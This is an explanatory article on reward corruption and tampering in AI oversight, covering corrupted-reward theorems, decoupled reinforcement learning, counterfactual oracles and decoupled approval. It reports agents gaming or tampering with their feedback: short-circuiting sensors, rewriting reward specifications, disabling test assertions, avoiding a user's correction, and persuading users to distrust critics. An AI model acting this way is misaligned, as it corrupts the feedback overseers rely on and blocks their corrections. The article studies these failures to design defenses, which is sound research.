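# Separating the evaluator from what it evaluates in AI oversight schemes

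## What it means to separate an evaluator from what it evaluates

Developers train and test AI systems with feedback, which may be a reward, a score, an approval rating or a verdict on how good a situation or an action is. The evaluator is whatever produces the feedback, whether a person, a program, another model or an organization. An evaluator can only use the information that reaches it, and the system being evaluated can often change that information.

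*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot with a sensor that registers its reward. When the robot steps into the shower, water short-circuits the sensor, which then reports the maximum reward for as long as the robot stays there. A robot built to collect as much reward as possible will therefore stay. Nobody programmed it to cheat, and it need not understand what happened to the sensor. The fault lies in the setup, because the behavior being evaluated, standing in the shower, also determines the sensor's reading.

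One design principle that addresses this problem is to compute feedback about a state from information that the state cannot corrupt. For example, a person could tell the robot how valuable standing in the shower is while they are both in the kitchen, where the robot is dry.

### A model of corrupted reward

The principle comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action given everything it has observed so far, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase total reward. The usual mathematical model of this, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent receives the reward the designer intended. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this an assumption of secure feedback, and note that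 it may be unrealistic for an agent that is part of the same world as the people and computers that produce its feedback.

The 2017 model drops the assumption by giving each state two rewards. The true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the one the designer intends and the only one the designer cares about. The observed reward is the one the agent receives. A corruption function takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward. In the kitchen it returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent's record holds states, actions and observed rewards, but never the true reward.

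Many learning methods cope with a noisy reward because random errors average out over repeated visits. Averaging does not remove corruption, which is systematic, so the reading in the shower is 1 on every visit.

Readings taken from other states could expose the fault, but an ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, a property that Everitt and colleagues call self-observation. The robot therefore learns nothing in the kitchen that could correct the inflated reading in the shower. Everitt and colleagues tested this problem on a grid of 25 tiles. One goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and empty tiles gave 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward below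 0.01. A developer who looked only at the observed reward would have thought the run had succeeded. Adding three more goal tiles did not help.

### Why more experience does not settle the matter

Even a cleverer agent cannot work out which readings to distrust without some assumption about the corruption. The 2017 paper proves this with a "no free lunch" theorem about regret. A policy's regret is the amount of true reward it misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any of the worlds it might be in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

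The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror, a state with true reward *r* has true reward 1 − *r*, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. In the first world, the kitchen reading is correct and the shower's true reward is 0. In the mirror world, the shower's true reward is 1 and the kitchen's is 0.4. Because the robot's observations are identical, any policy behaves the same way in both worlds, and a policy that earns true reward *G* over *t* steps in the first world earns *t* − *G* in the mirror.

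If *M* and *m* are the most and the least that any policy can earn in the first world, the regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror the best policy earns *t* − *m*, so the regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them must be at least half of that. Choosing the world in which *M* − *m* is largest gives the theorem's bound. For the robot over 100 steps, *M* is 60 and *m* is 0. Baking all the time gives a regret of 0 in the first world and 60 in the mirror, while dividing the time equally between the two rooms gives a regret of 30 in both worlds.

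An agent can do badly even when reward corruption is moderately restricted. This matters because a theorem that allows every conceivable corruption may seem too pessimistic, since observed reward then need have no connection with true reward. Everitt and colleagues also construct a set of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can move to any state and stay there. In these worlds, an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward still has worst-case regret close to the maximum, the same as a naive reward-seeker. It cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles in the state with the highest observed reward, which may be one of them.

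*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a related result for an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from observation. If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation refutes that conclusion.

Information from a second channel can break such ties. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the mirror worlds into a small game for language models. Two buttons pay out and a scorekeeper reports the results. If the reports suddenly reverse, either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to lie, and no number of further reports can show which. One independently verified record of what a single round paid can. With such a record, Qwen2.5-72B identified a lying scorekeeper every time,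 but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38% of cases in which nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report. It made no mistakes in those cases when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the task. The models tested are well behind current ones and had to answer with a single letter, without room to reason, so the error rate is weak evidence about today's systems. The experiment does show that an evaluator can be given clean information and still fail to use it correctly.

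### The path to keep and the path to cut

An evaluator is separate from the state it evaluates when the state can change the information used to evaluate it only by being better or worse. The state must still influence the evaluator, because feedback that doesn't depend on the state carries no information about it. A sensor fixed at 0.5, for example, would give the most secure feedback possible, since nothing the robot does could corrupt the reading, but it would be useless for judging what the robot is doing.

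Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, draw this as two causal paths from an action to a later reward. In their example, the user wants an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area on a grid that also contains rocks. Words on the grid spell out what earns reward, and the agent can push them around. The designer wants the agent to use the path that runs through the positions of the diamonds, but the agent can also affect its reward through the words. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns most by pushing the reward word first and then collecting rocks. A standard learner soon found this strategy, and it earned more reward but collected fewer diamonds than an agent that left the words alone.

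Using the second path is tampering, which means that the agent's own actions corrupt the feedback by interfering with the process that produces it. Gaming instead exploits a flaw in the scoring rule. In a boat-racing game that the 2017 paper describes, an agent circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than winning. The scoring program worked exactly as built, and the agent influenced it only by playing the game. Separation defends against tampering but not gaming, since even a perfectly separated evaluator will reward the wrong behavior if its rule is bad.

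For some years tampering was mostly a theoretical worry. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for it. Tampering now happens in practice. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites a series of studies in which agents working on computer tasks disabled assertions (the checks inside a test program), leaked the answer labels or falsified intermediate measurements. It also raises the concern that when agents rewrite their own supporting code, later versions inherit whatever an earlier version did to the checks.

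One remedy is to isolate or encrypt the feedback process. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such protections to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most of them. Another remedy is to change where the feedback comes from. *Robust Delegation* (2018), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that in standard reinforcement learning the feedback about a state comes from that same state, while in decoupled reinforcement learning it comes from some other state.

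### Corruption that leaves comparisons intact

Some purposes require less than full separation. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies feedback in which the observed score equals the true score plus an offset. The offset may depend on the state the agent has brought about, but not on which option the evaluator is scoring, so it shifts every option's score equally and preserves the differences between them. If a button adds 10 to every score, two options truly worth 3 and 5 score 13 and 15, and the second is still better by 2. If the button instead overwrote every score with 10, the difference would vanish and no algorithm could recover it.

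Neutral corruption is harmless only when it shifts every score being compared by the same amount. An ordinary learner violates this condition because it scores each action by the feedback it receives after taking it. Suppose pressing the button is truly worth 3 and leaving it alone is worth 5, but pressing it adds 10 to the feedback. Pressing then scores 13 and leaving it alone scores 5, so the agent learns to press. In decoupled approval, an algorithm from Uesato and colleagues, the agent instead requests a score for an action chosen independently of the one it takes.

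The weaker condition also protects only comparisons, not absolute scores, so a developer who releases any system that scores above 10 would release both options in the example. The paper acknowledges that plenty of realistic corruption is not neutral. Its opening example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings and may gradually change the user. Comparisons stay the same if the user comes to rate everything a point higher, but the ranking changes if the user comes to prefer whatever is easiest for the assistant to provide.

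### Corrupting the rule and corrupting its inputs

An evaluator that runs as a program has two parts an agent might reach: the rule that turns information into a score, and the information itself. Protecting one can leave the other unprotected.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates an attack on an agent's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program scores each future moment by whatever function it will have at that moment, submitting the command is its best option. If it scores imagined futures by its present function, the command is a bad move. After the replacement, every chess move would earn a 1, so the program would have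 no reason to play well and would lose games, and those losses score badly under the present function. The paper proves more generally that an agent makes only harmless modifications if it foresees how they will change its later choices and judges the results by its present function.

The 2021 paper applies the idea to reward functions and credits it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. At step *k* the agent imagines future states and adds up the rewards that the function in force at step *k* assigns to them, even if a different function may be in force later. No action can change the function already in force when the agent chooses, so an action can't raise its calculated score by changing the reward function. The argument requires that the stored function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the score of a state depend on the state alone. The first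 requirement fails if the agent could win people's cooperation by visibly changing its reward function.

This protection extends to mistaken reward functions. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions, even though it will not. This variant has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

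Either version can still tamper with the inputs. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, the theorem is said not to rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it reports a win. Ring and Orseau had already modeled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change its own observations. Once a reward-seeking agent is confident enough that the box exists, it sets the box to show a reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a two-thirds probability that the box exists is enough. Of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside.

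One countermeasure is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds over its camera lens may still need to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what the camera will show once the pictures come off. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this can work if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. Both conditions are demanding for a learned model whose internal states nobody designed. An agent can also tamper with human preferences, which are outside the machine. MIRI remarks that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," based on the example of an agent that correctly locates value in human preferences but might still gain by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

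### Four questions for an oversight scheme

A claim that an evaluator is independent of what it evaluates can be hard to assess. Asking four narrower questions makes it easier, and we can try them on the example of the person in the kitchen.

An evaluator's vantage point is what it sees, including when it observes and through which channel. The person knows about showers in general and perhaps has a description from the robot, but does not rely on the wet sensor.

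How could the evaluated state alter that information? Water can no longer affect the evaluation, but a wrong description from the robot can if the person relies on it.

The scheme assumes that the robot hears the answer correctly in the kitchen and that the person knows what the designer wants.

Separating the evaluator from what it evaluates limits the information the evaluator has. Because the person is not in the bathroom, they are safe from the short circuit but cannot tell whether the robot has left the tap running.

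## Learning the value of a state from other states

When the person in the kitchen tells the robot about the shower, the robot learns about a state it is not in. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not model such reports. Everitt and colleagues introduced a model that does, called decoupled reinforcement learning, and worked out when an agent can learn the true reward of every state from such reports, even if some of the reports are false.

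### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

A simpler fix would change the agent's goal but not its data. The agent could treat each reading as evidence about true reward, and stay out of the shower once it inferred that the sensor there was faulty. It would assign a probability to each world it might be in, update those probabilities as it explored, and choose the policy with the highest expected true reward.

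Even this agent fails in the worlds that Everitt and colleagues built with at most two corrupt states. Their condition that good states be plentiful means that, for any threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the possibly corrupt states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of at least 0.5. With *n* possibly corrupt states, the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*.

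An example with ten rooms shows why. Suppose their readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent visits them all and settles in the room that reads 1. In another world with the same readings, that room is truly worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1. Only two readings are false, and there are as many good rooms as before. The agent sees nothing different, so it settles in the same room and earns 0.1 per step, while the best policy earns 1. If its initial beliefs had led it to prefer the room that reads 0.7, it would fail in the same way in a world where that room is worth 0.1. The proof requires only that the agent end up preferring one room to all the others, which happens for almost any initial beliefs.

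Adding rooms with guaranteed sensors would not help, because a reading taken in such a room concerns only that room.

The agent also needs a rule for how likely each reading is, given the true reward. The designer has to supply this rule because the agent never sees the true reward and so cannot learn the rule from experience. Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out that one popular rule assumes the data come from a person acting more or less rationally toward their goals, which does not describe data the agent has tampered with.

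### Reports about other states

In the decoupled model, an agent in state *s* sees the name of a randomly chosen state *s′*, which may differ from *s*, and a reported reward for *s′*. The report is blank if the reward of *s′* is not observable from *s*. Corruption is now a mismatch between the true reward of *s′* and the reward reported for it in *s*. The same state can therefore have one reported reward in the kitchen and another in the shower, and the agent can compare them. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about a state other than the current one is blank.

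An observation graph shows which comparisons are possible. It has a dot for each state and an arrow from *s* to *s′* wherever the reward of *s′* is observable from *s*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has only one arrow, which leads back to the same dot. In a decoupled graph, several arrows may lead to the same dot, so the agent can check that state's reward from several states.

Everitt and colleagues fit three existing proposals into this model. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person act and infers what the person wants. If the person goes from the hall into the kitchen instead of the bathroom, the agent learns that going to the kitchen is worth at least as much to them as going to the bathroom. The arrows from the hall therefore lead to places a few steps away, and they carry only relative values.

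Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that agents learn values from stories, including news, fairy tales, novels and films. A story can describe almost anything, so in any state where the agent can hear stories, it can get information about the value of every state that a story can describe.

The remaining proposal is a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. If the person does this when the robot is back in the laboratory, where engineers have checked the equipment, the laboratory has an arrow to every state the person can evaluate.

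### Two rooms, one of which may be corrupt

The smallest useful example has two states, a bathroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. We can write (0, 1) for a bathroom worth 0 and a kitchen worth 1.

Suppose an ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in the bathroom and 1 in the kitchen. A decoupled learner receives reward readings for both rooms while in each room, and in this example it gets (0, 1) both times. The table lists which rooms would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

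| True rewards (bathroom, kitchen) | Corrupt rooms, given the ordinary learner's readings | Corrupt rooms, given the decoupled learner's reports |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | kitchen | both |
| (0, 1) | none | none |
| (1, 0) | both | both |
| (1, 1) | bathroom | both |

Since at most one room is corrupt, the ordinary learner can rule out only (1, 0), which leaves three possibilities. The decoupled learner can rule out all but (0, 1).

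This works because the reports agree. If the agent heard (0, 1) in the bathroom and (1, 0) in the kitchen, it would know that one of the rooms was corrupt but not which one. A report on both rooms from a third room would show which pair was correct.

### How many observers are enough

The general theorem counts the places from which each state is observable. A place is corrupt if even one of the reports available there is false, and *q* is the largest number of places that might be corrupt. A safe state is one where the designers have ensured that every report is true. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, provided that each state is observable from either:

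- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2*q* states.

A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. If there is no such report, the agent takes a majority vote. At most *q* of the reports about a state can be wrong, so with more than 2*q* reports, at least *q* + 1 are right. The right ones all give the same value, so that value wins. If three states might be corrupt, seven observers are enough. With six, three false reports could agree and tie with the three true ones. The two-room example has exactly 2*q* observers, so the theorem does not cover it, and the agent depended on hearing reports that happened to agree.

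Everitt and colleagues mention that somewhat weaker conditions would suffice if the agent excluded corrupt states as it found them. Suppose *q*, the maximum number of corrupt states, is three and the agent has already found two. At most one remains, so three observers from among the other states are enough to determine any state's value.

If corruption were random, an agent could get mostly true readings by returning to the same state many times. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies this easier case, in which an adversary can replace each reading with a fixed probability below one half. The shower's sensor is wrong on every visit, so the agent needs true readings from other states.

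A finite learning time can still be very long. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has received a report about every state from every state, and the bound on the expected time grows exponentially with the distance between states. For a five-by-five grid with five possible actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, although there are only 625 reports to collect. An agent that explores less randomly should need far fewer steps. Receiving reports about random states is also inefficient, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn faster from feedback about states it visits.

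Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, for which the proof uses a standard algorithm, UCRL2. If UCRL2 succeeds, its regret over *t* steps grows roughly like √*t*. The chance of failure can be as low as 1/√*t*, and a failure adds at most *t* to the regret, so failures also add only about √*t* to the expected regret. Exploration adds a fixed amount. Total regret therefore grows more slowly than *t*, and the average regret per step goes to zero.

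The same holds for the agent that treats reward as evidence, which did badly in the ten rooms. It always picks the policy with the lowest expected regret under its own beliefs. If its regret grew in proportion to time in any world it considered possible, the explore-then-learn policy would eventually have a lower expected regret, and the agent would have picked that policy instead. Better data are therefore enough to fix the agent's performance without changing how it reasons.

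### Watching a person is a borderline case

Stories can meet the majority condition, since an agent can hear about the same situation in many places. Careful evaluation can meet the safe-state condition if done in the laboratory, but it is resource-intensive. Uesato and colleagues object that methods for identifying tampered feedback either require substantial resources for checks or leave the agent an incentive to exploit whatever the checks miss.

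Inverse reinforcement learning may fail both conditions, because the agent learns only about states near the person it is watching. Everitt and colleagues gave a counterexample to some researchers' earlier argument that such agents are immune to corruption. The argument was that these agents use what they observe only as evidence and have no incentive to falsify it.

A robot and a person share a study and a lounge. When the robot waits in the lounge, it always sees the person trying to stay there, yet half the time they end up in the study. Two explanations predict exactly what the robot sees. The person may like the lounge and succeed in staying only half the time, or may prefer the study and succeed in leaving half the time, while the robot mistakes each attempt to leave for an attempt to stay. Waiting in the study doesn't help the robot tell which is right, because the person's choices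 there don't affect where the two go next. If the robot considers faulty perception less likely, it will keep them both in the lounge permanently, which is the worst possible result for a person who prefers the study.

The counterexample is somewhat contrived, and Everitt and colleagues concede that these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners, which can fail because of a single faulty sensor. They recommend combining sources of evidence, much as people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgments.

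### When false reports agree

The theorem requires that, in most places, the agent receives only true reports. That is plausible if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state the report is about. Water in the robot's sensor may garble every report it receives in the shower, but it does not affect the reports it receives in the kitchen.

By contrast, a supervisor who wrongly believes that standing in the shower is good for the robot will recommend it in the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory. Because one false report is enough to make a place corrupt, this belief corrupts every place where the robot can consult the supervisor, including the laboratory that the engineers thought was safe. The reports all agree, so the robot cannot tell this world from one without corruption. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and biased selections of stories probably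 call for other assumptions.

Corruption of the feedback can also depend on the query. Uesato and colleagues describe "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback only on queries about those same actions. The robot would still receive accurate feedback on everything else.

In other cases, feedback stays corrupt after the agent leaves the state where the corruption began. REALab, the simulated environment from Kumar and colleagues, stores a reward as the distance between a base block and an offset block, both of which the agent can push. The system repositions the offset block whenever it writes a new reward, so pushing that block falsifies a reading only until the next reward arrives. But pushing the base block falsifies every later reading, wherever the agent goes, because the system still measures from the block's original position. A modeler could include the base block's position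 in the description of each state, but then every state after the push would be corrupt. If the agent could not undo the push, the model would also violate the theorem's requirement that the agent be able to get from any state to any other.

People can also change permanently. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that persuades its user not to trust sources likely to criticize it. This removes true reports, so the assistant wins the vote without having to add false ones.

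Counting places can also overstate the evidence. If a robot hears about the shower in seven rooms, but all seven speakers play the same recording, it has only one independent report. An error in the recording corrupts all seven rooms, so *q* is at least seven and a majority vote can't correct it. A designer using the theorem should therefore choose *q* based on how many places a single fault could affect.

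Even with independent sources, the agent has to know where it is to sort its reports by place. Everitt and colleagues assume that it does, and leave open what happens when the signal about its location is itself corrupt.

### Giving a language model the missing report

The theorem shows that the right answer is available, but an agent still has to find it. Nik Khah tested whether an agent can do so in the game of two buttons and a scorekeeper, with a verified record serving as a report from a safe state.

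After the fourth round, the buttons' payouts may swap, and the scorekeeper may start reversing every result. Either, both, or neither can happen. A scorekeeper who starts lying never stops, so one verified record is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is honest. Khah built 64 versions of the game, wrote each in four styles, and asked three models whether the scorekeeper was honest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

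| Situation | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, payouts unchanged | 84.4 | 61.7 | 74.2 |
| Honest, payouts swapped | 75.8 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Lying, payouts unchanged | 93.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Lying, payouts swapped | 93.8 | 100 | 99.6 |

All three models recognized liars far more reliably than honest scorekeepers. Some of the low scores may reflect trouble reading the prompt. When the prompt stated outright that the payouts had swapped and the scorekeeper was honest, Llama still got only 74% right and the larger Qwen model 89%, both below the 90% floor that Khah set in advance. Trouble reading the prompt doesn't explain the larger Qwen model's 61.7%, since the model could read those prompts.

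Details that should not matter changed the models' verdicts on honest scorekeepers. The larger Qwen model's accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points when the record covered the sixth round instead of the fifth. Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest". Llama also answered "lying" more often when it was given evidence that the scorekeeper was honest. When told that the scorekeeper had not started lying and then shown a record that matched the report, it still answered "lying" 29% of the time.

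Models that correctly identified a lying scorekeeper did not reliably choose the right button either. In a separate prompt, Khah asked which of two new buttons was the winning one. If the scorekeeper reverses every result, the answer is the button reported as losing. In games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, more than 80% of the time they still chose the button the liar reported as winning. They could not see their earlier verdict, so they would have had to work it out again.

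False accusations can also undermine the majority vote. Suppose the agent hears about a state from three places, at most one of which is corrupt. If it wrongly discards an honest place, it may be left with one true report and one false one, and no way to choose between them.

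## Decoupled approval: scoring an action other than the one taken

Decoupled approval, a 2020 algorithm from Uesato and colleagues, trains the agent only on scores for actions drawn separately from the ones it takes. Neutral corruption, which shifts every option's score by the same amount, then cancels out on average. The algorithm does not try to find or correct false reports, whereas a majority vote works by outnumbering them.

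### Approval and unread answers

The algorithm builds on approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action it expects an overseer to rate highest. This rating, called approval, already includes the overseer's judgment of the action's long-term consequences.

Because approval already accounts for an action's future consequences, training can be myopic, meaning that only the immediate feedback on an action reinforces it. The agent then gains nothing by acting now to raise its later scores.

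Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had separated feedback from influence in another way. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. If investors believe a prediction that a company will fail, they may pull out and make it come true. The paper's counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Each answer has a small probability of being hidden from everyone, which the paper calls an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic process later scores the answer against the real outcome. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero.

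If *F* is the quantity in question and *o* the answer, the score in an erasure can be −(*F* − *o*)². The best answer is then the expected value of *F*. Since the oracle is scored only in erasures, its best answer is the value it would expect if nobody read that answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*. When the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on public ones. For one company, the correct unread prediction is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle that learned from public predictions could have reached zero error by predicting 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Learning only from unread predictions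 gives the counterfactual oracle no incentive to make that self-fulfilling prediction.

Later papers restated the design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws it as two copies of the world, and the copy where people read the answer does not affect the reward. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

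The original design works only for questions that someone can settle without having read the answer. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment even when the prediction is erased. The oracle must also be unable to foresee which answers the system will erase, or it could behave well only in those cases. Another problem is that erasing one oracle's answer does not hide the answers of other oracles. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagines several groups that each build their own stock-market oracle. When one group's prediction is erased, the others still move the market, so the oracles could learn from one another's influence to make manipulative predictions.

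Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced decoupled approval as closely related to approval direction and the counterfactual oracle. Actions are rated in advance, as in approval direction. Like the counterfactual oracle, it separates the output that affects the world from the output used for training, but it does so at every step and without hiding anything.

### One draw to act on, another to learn from

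Uesato and colleagues explain their algorithm by way of a simpler one that would be impractical. Before each action, the agent sends a person a description of what it is about to do and waits for a score. Even if the action would tamper with the feedback, its own score has already arrived. The drawback is that a person has to keep up with every step. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait:

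1. The agent observes the current state *s*.
2. It draws an action *a* from its policy. Independently, it draws a query *k* from the same policy.
3. It takes action *a*, which brings about the next state *s′*.
4. The evaluator rates *k* as something to do in state *s*. The true approval is δ(*s*, *k*), but the agent receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s′*), where *c*(*s′*) is the offset that corruption adds in the new state.
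5. The agent makes *k* more or less likely according to the score it received. It learns nothing directly about *a*.

The two draws sometimes pick the same action by chance. If the agent always made the two draws match, the procedure would be ordinary approval learning.

The fourth step assumes neutral corruption, since *c* depends on *s′* but not on *k*. Uesato and colleagues call this additive, query-independent corruption.

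Their smallest example has two actions. Doing the task earns an approval of 1, while pressing a button earns 0 but adds 10 to the displayed score. An ordinary approval learner is scored on the action it has just taken, so it receives 1 for the task and 10 for the button, and learns to press the button. The next table shows what a decoupled learner receives.

| Action taken | Action scored | True approval | Displayed score |
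|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 1 | 1 |
| Task | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Task | 1 | 11 |
| Press | Press | 0 | 10 |

If the agent presses the button half the time, each row is equally likely. Queries about the task then average 6 and queries about pressing average 5. The button adds 5 to both averages, so the true gap of 1 is unchanged. If the agent presses with probability *p*, the averages are 1 + 10*p* and 10*p*, so the gap is 1 however often it presses.

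The evaluator doesn't need to know that the button changes the display. It gives pressing a 0 because pressing doesn't get the task done. Uesato and colleagues stress this advantage because an evaluator will rarely recognize every form of tampering.

Lasting corruption can be harmless too. If one press added 10 to every later score, the scores for both actions would still rise together.

### Why the offset cancels, and what it still costs

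Uesato and colleagues built the idea into two standard learning methods. One is policy gradients, in which the policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. After each query, the decoupled version changes them as follows:

θ ← θ + α · [δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s′*)] · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

Here π(*k* | *s*) is the probability that the policy picks *k* in state *s*, ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which to change θ to make *k* more likely, and α is a small step size. A high score therefore pushes the policy toward *k* more than a low score does.

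The offset contributes *c*(*s′*) · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) to this update. The action taken determines *s′*, up to chance, and the agent drew *k* independently of that action, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E[*c*(*s′*)] · E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

The second average is always zero. It weights each query's direction, ∇ log π, by the query's probability, π, and π · ∇ log π equals ∇π. The sum over all queries is therefore the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. A policy can make one action more likely only by making others less likely, so the updates from an equal bonus for every query cancel out. If the agent instead asks about the action it took, *k* helps determine *s′*, so the average no longer splits into two factors and the offset stays in the update.

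The offset cancels only on average and is still present in each single update. Let θ be a single number, the log-odds of pressing the button. At a press probability of 0.5, and leaving out α, a query about pressing changes θ by plus half the displayed score, and a query about the task changes it by minus half. The rows of the table give changes of −0.5, 0, −5.5 and 5, which average −0.25. The average is the same without corruption, but corruption raises the standard deviation of a single update from 0.25 to about 3.7, so the learner would need about 220 times as many queries to estimate the right direction equally well. Subtracting the average score from each score first, a common remedy, reduces the standard deviation only to 2.5.

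Uesato and colleagues proved that this method's average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval. This does not guarantee that a neural network ends up with the best policy, because even uncorrupted training can get stuck. They also tested the method in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments in which the corruptions were larger than the rewards. In every environment, the decoupled learner earned more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. Ordinary approval learning reached that level in 35% of the environments.

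### Q-learning needs a correction

The other version uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it toward each new score. Drawing the action and the query independently was not enough here. In the button example, both estimates started at 5, and the estimate for pressing stayed above the estimate for the task on almost every step.

This happens because the policy keeps changing. While pressing has the higher estimate, the agent mostly presses and mostly asks about pressing. Its rare queries about the task usually return 11, so the task's estimate climbs slowly until it exceeds the estimate for pressing. The agent then switches to mostly doing the task and asking about it. Those queries now return 1, and the task's estimate quickly drops back below the estimate for pressing. The action taken and the action queried are drawn independently at each step, but they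 are correlated over the whole of training because both come from the same changing policy, so queries about pressing tend to fall in periods when the agent is pressing.

Uesato and colleagues correct for this by dividing the step size for each query by the probability of making that query. Each rare query then changes its estimate more, so both estimates move at the same average rate. They proved that, with this correction, the differences between estimates converge to the true differences in approval. The proof assumes neutral corruption and an environment small enough for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every action in every state.

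Each variant ran 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the learner preferred the task more than 80% of the time in 98% of the runs. Without it, the learner did so in 15% of the runs, all of which had lucky starting estimates. With ordinary approval Q-learning, it never did. A developer who left out this one factor in the step size would therefore have a learner that usually tampers, even though the evaluator, feedback and separate draws were as intended.

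### Actions that raise only their own score

The guarantees fail for self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the query is about that same action. For example, an assistant might convince its user that being persuaded is good for them, and the user would then rate only persuasion more highly.

Suppose pressing the button adds 10 only to scores for pressing. A query about the task always returns 1. A query about pressing returns 10 if the agent has just pressed the button and 0 otherwise, so it averages 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent presses. At *p* = 0.5, pressing averages 5, compared with 1 for the task, and pressing has the higher average whenever *p* exceeds 0.1.

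When the probability of pressing the button is below 0.1, the task still has the higher average score. Training then makes pressing rarer, which lowers the button's average score further. An ordinary approval learner lacks this protection because it receives the full 10 every time it presses, however rarely that is. The decoupled learner receives the inflated score only when it draws the button twice in the same step. If it presses 5% of the time, that happens on average once in 400 steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a high-probability guarantee is possible as long as self-aggrandizing actions remain unlikely throughout training, but they did not prove one.

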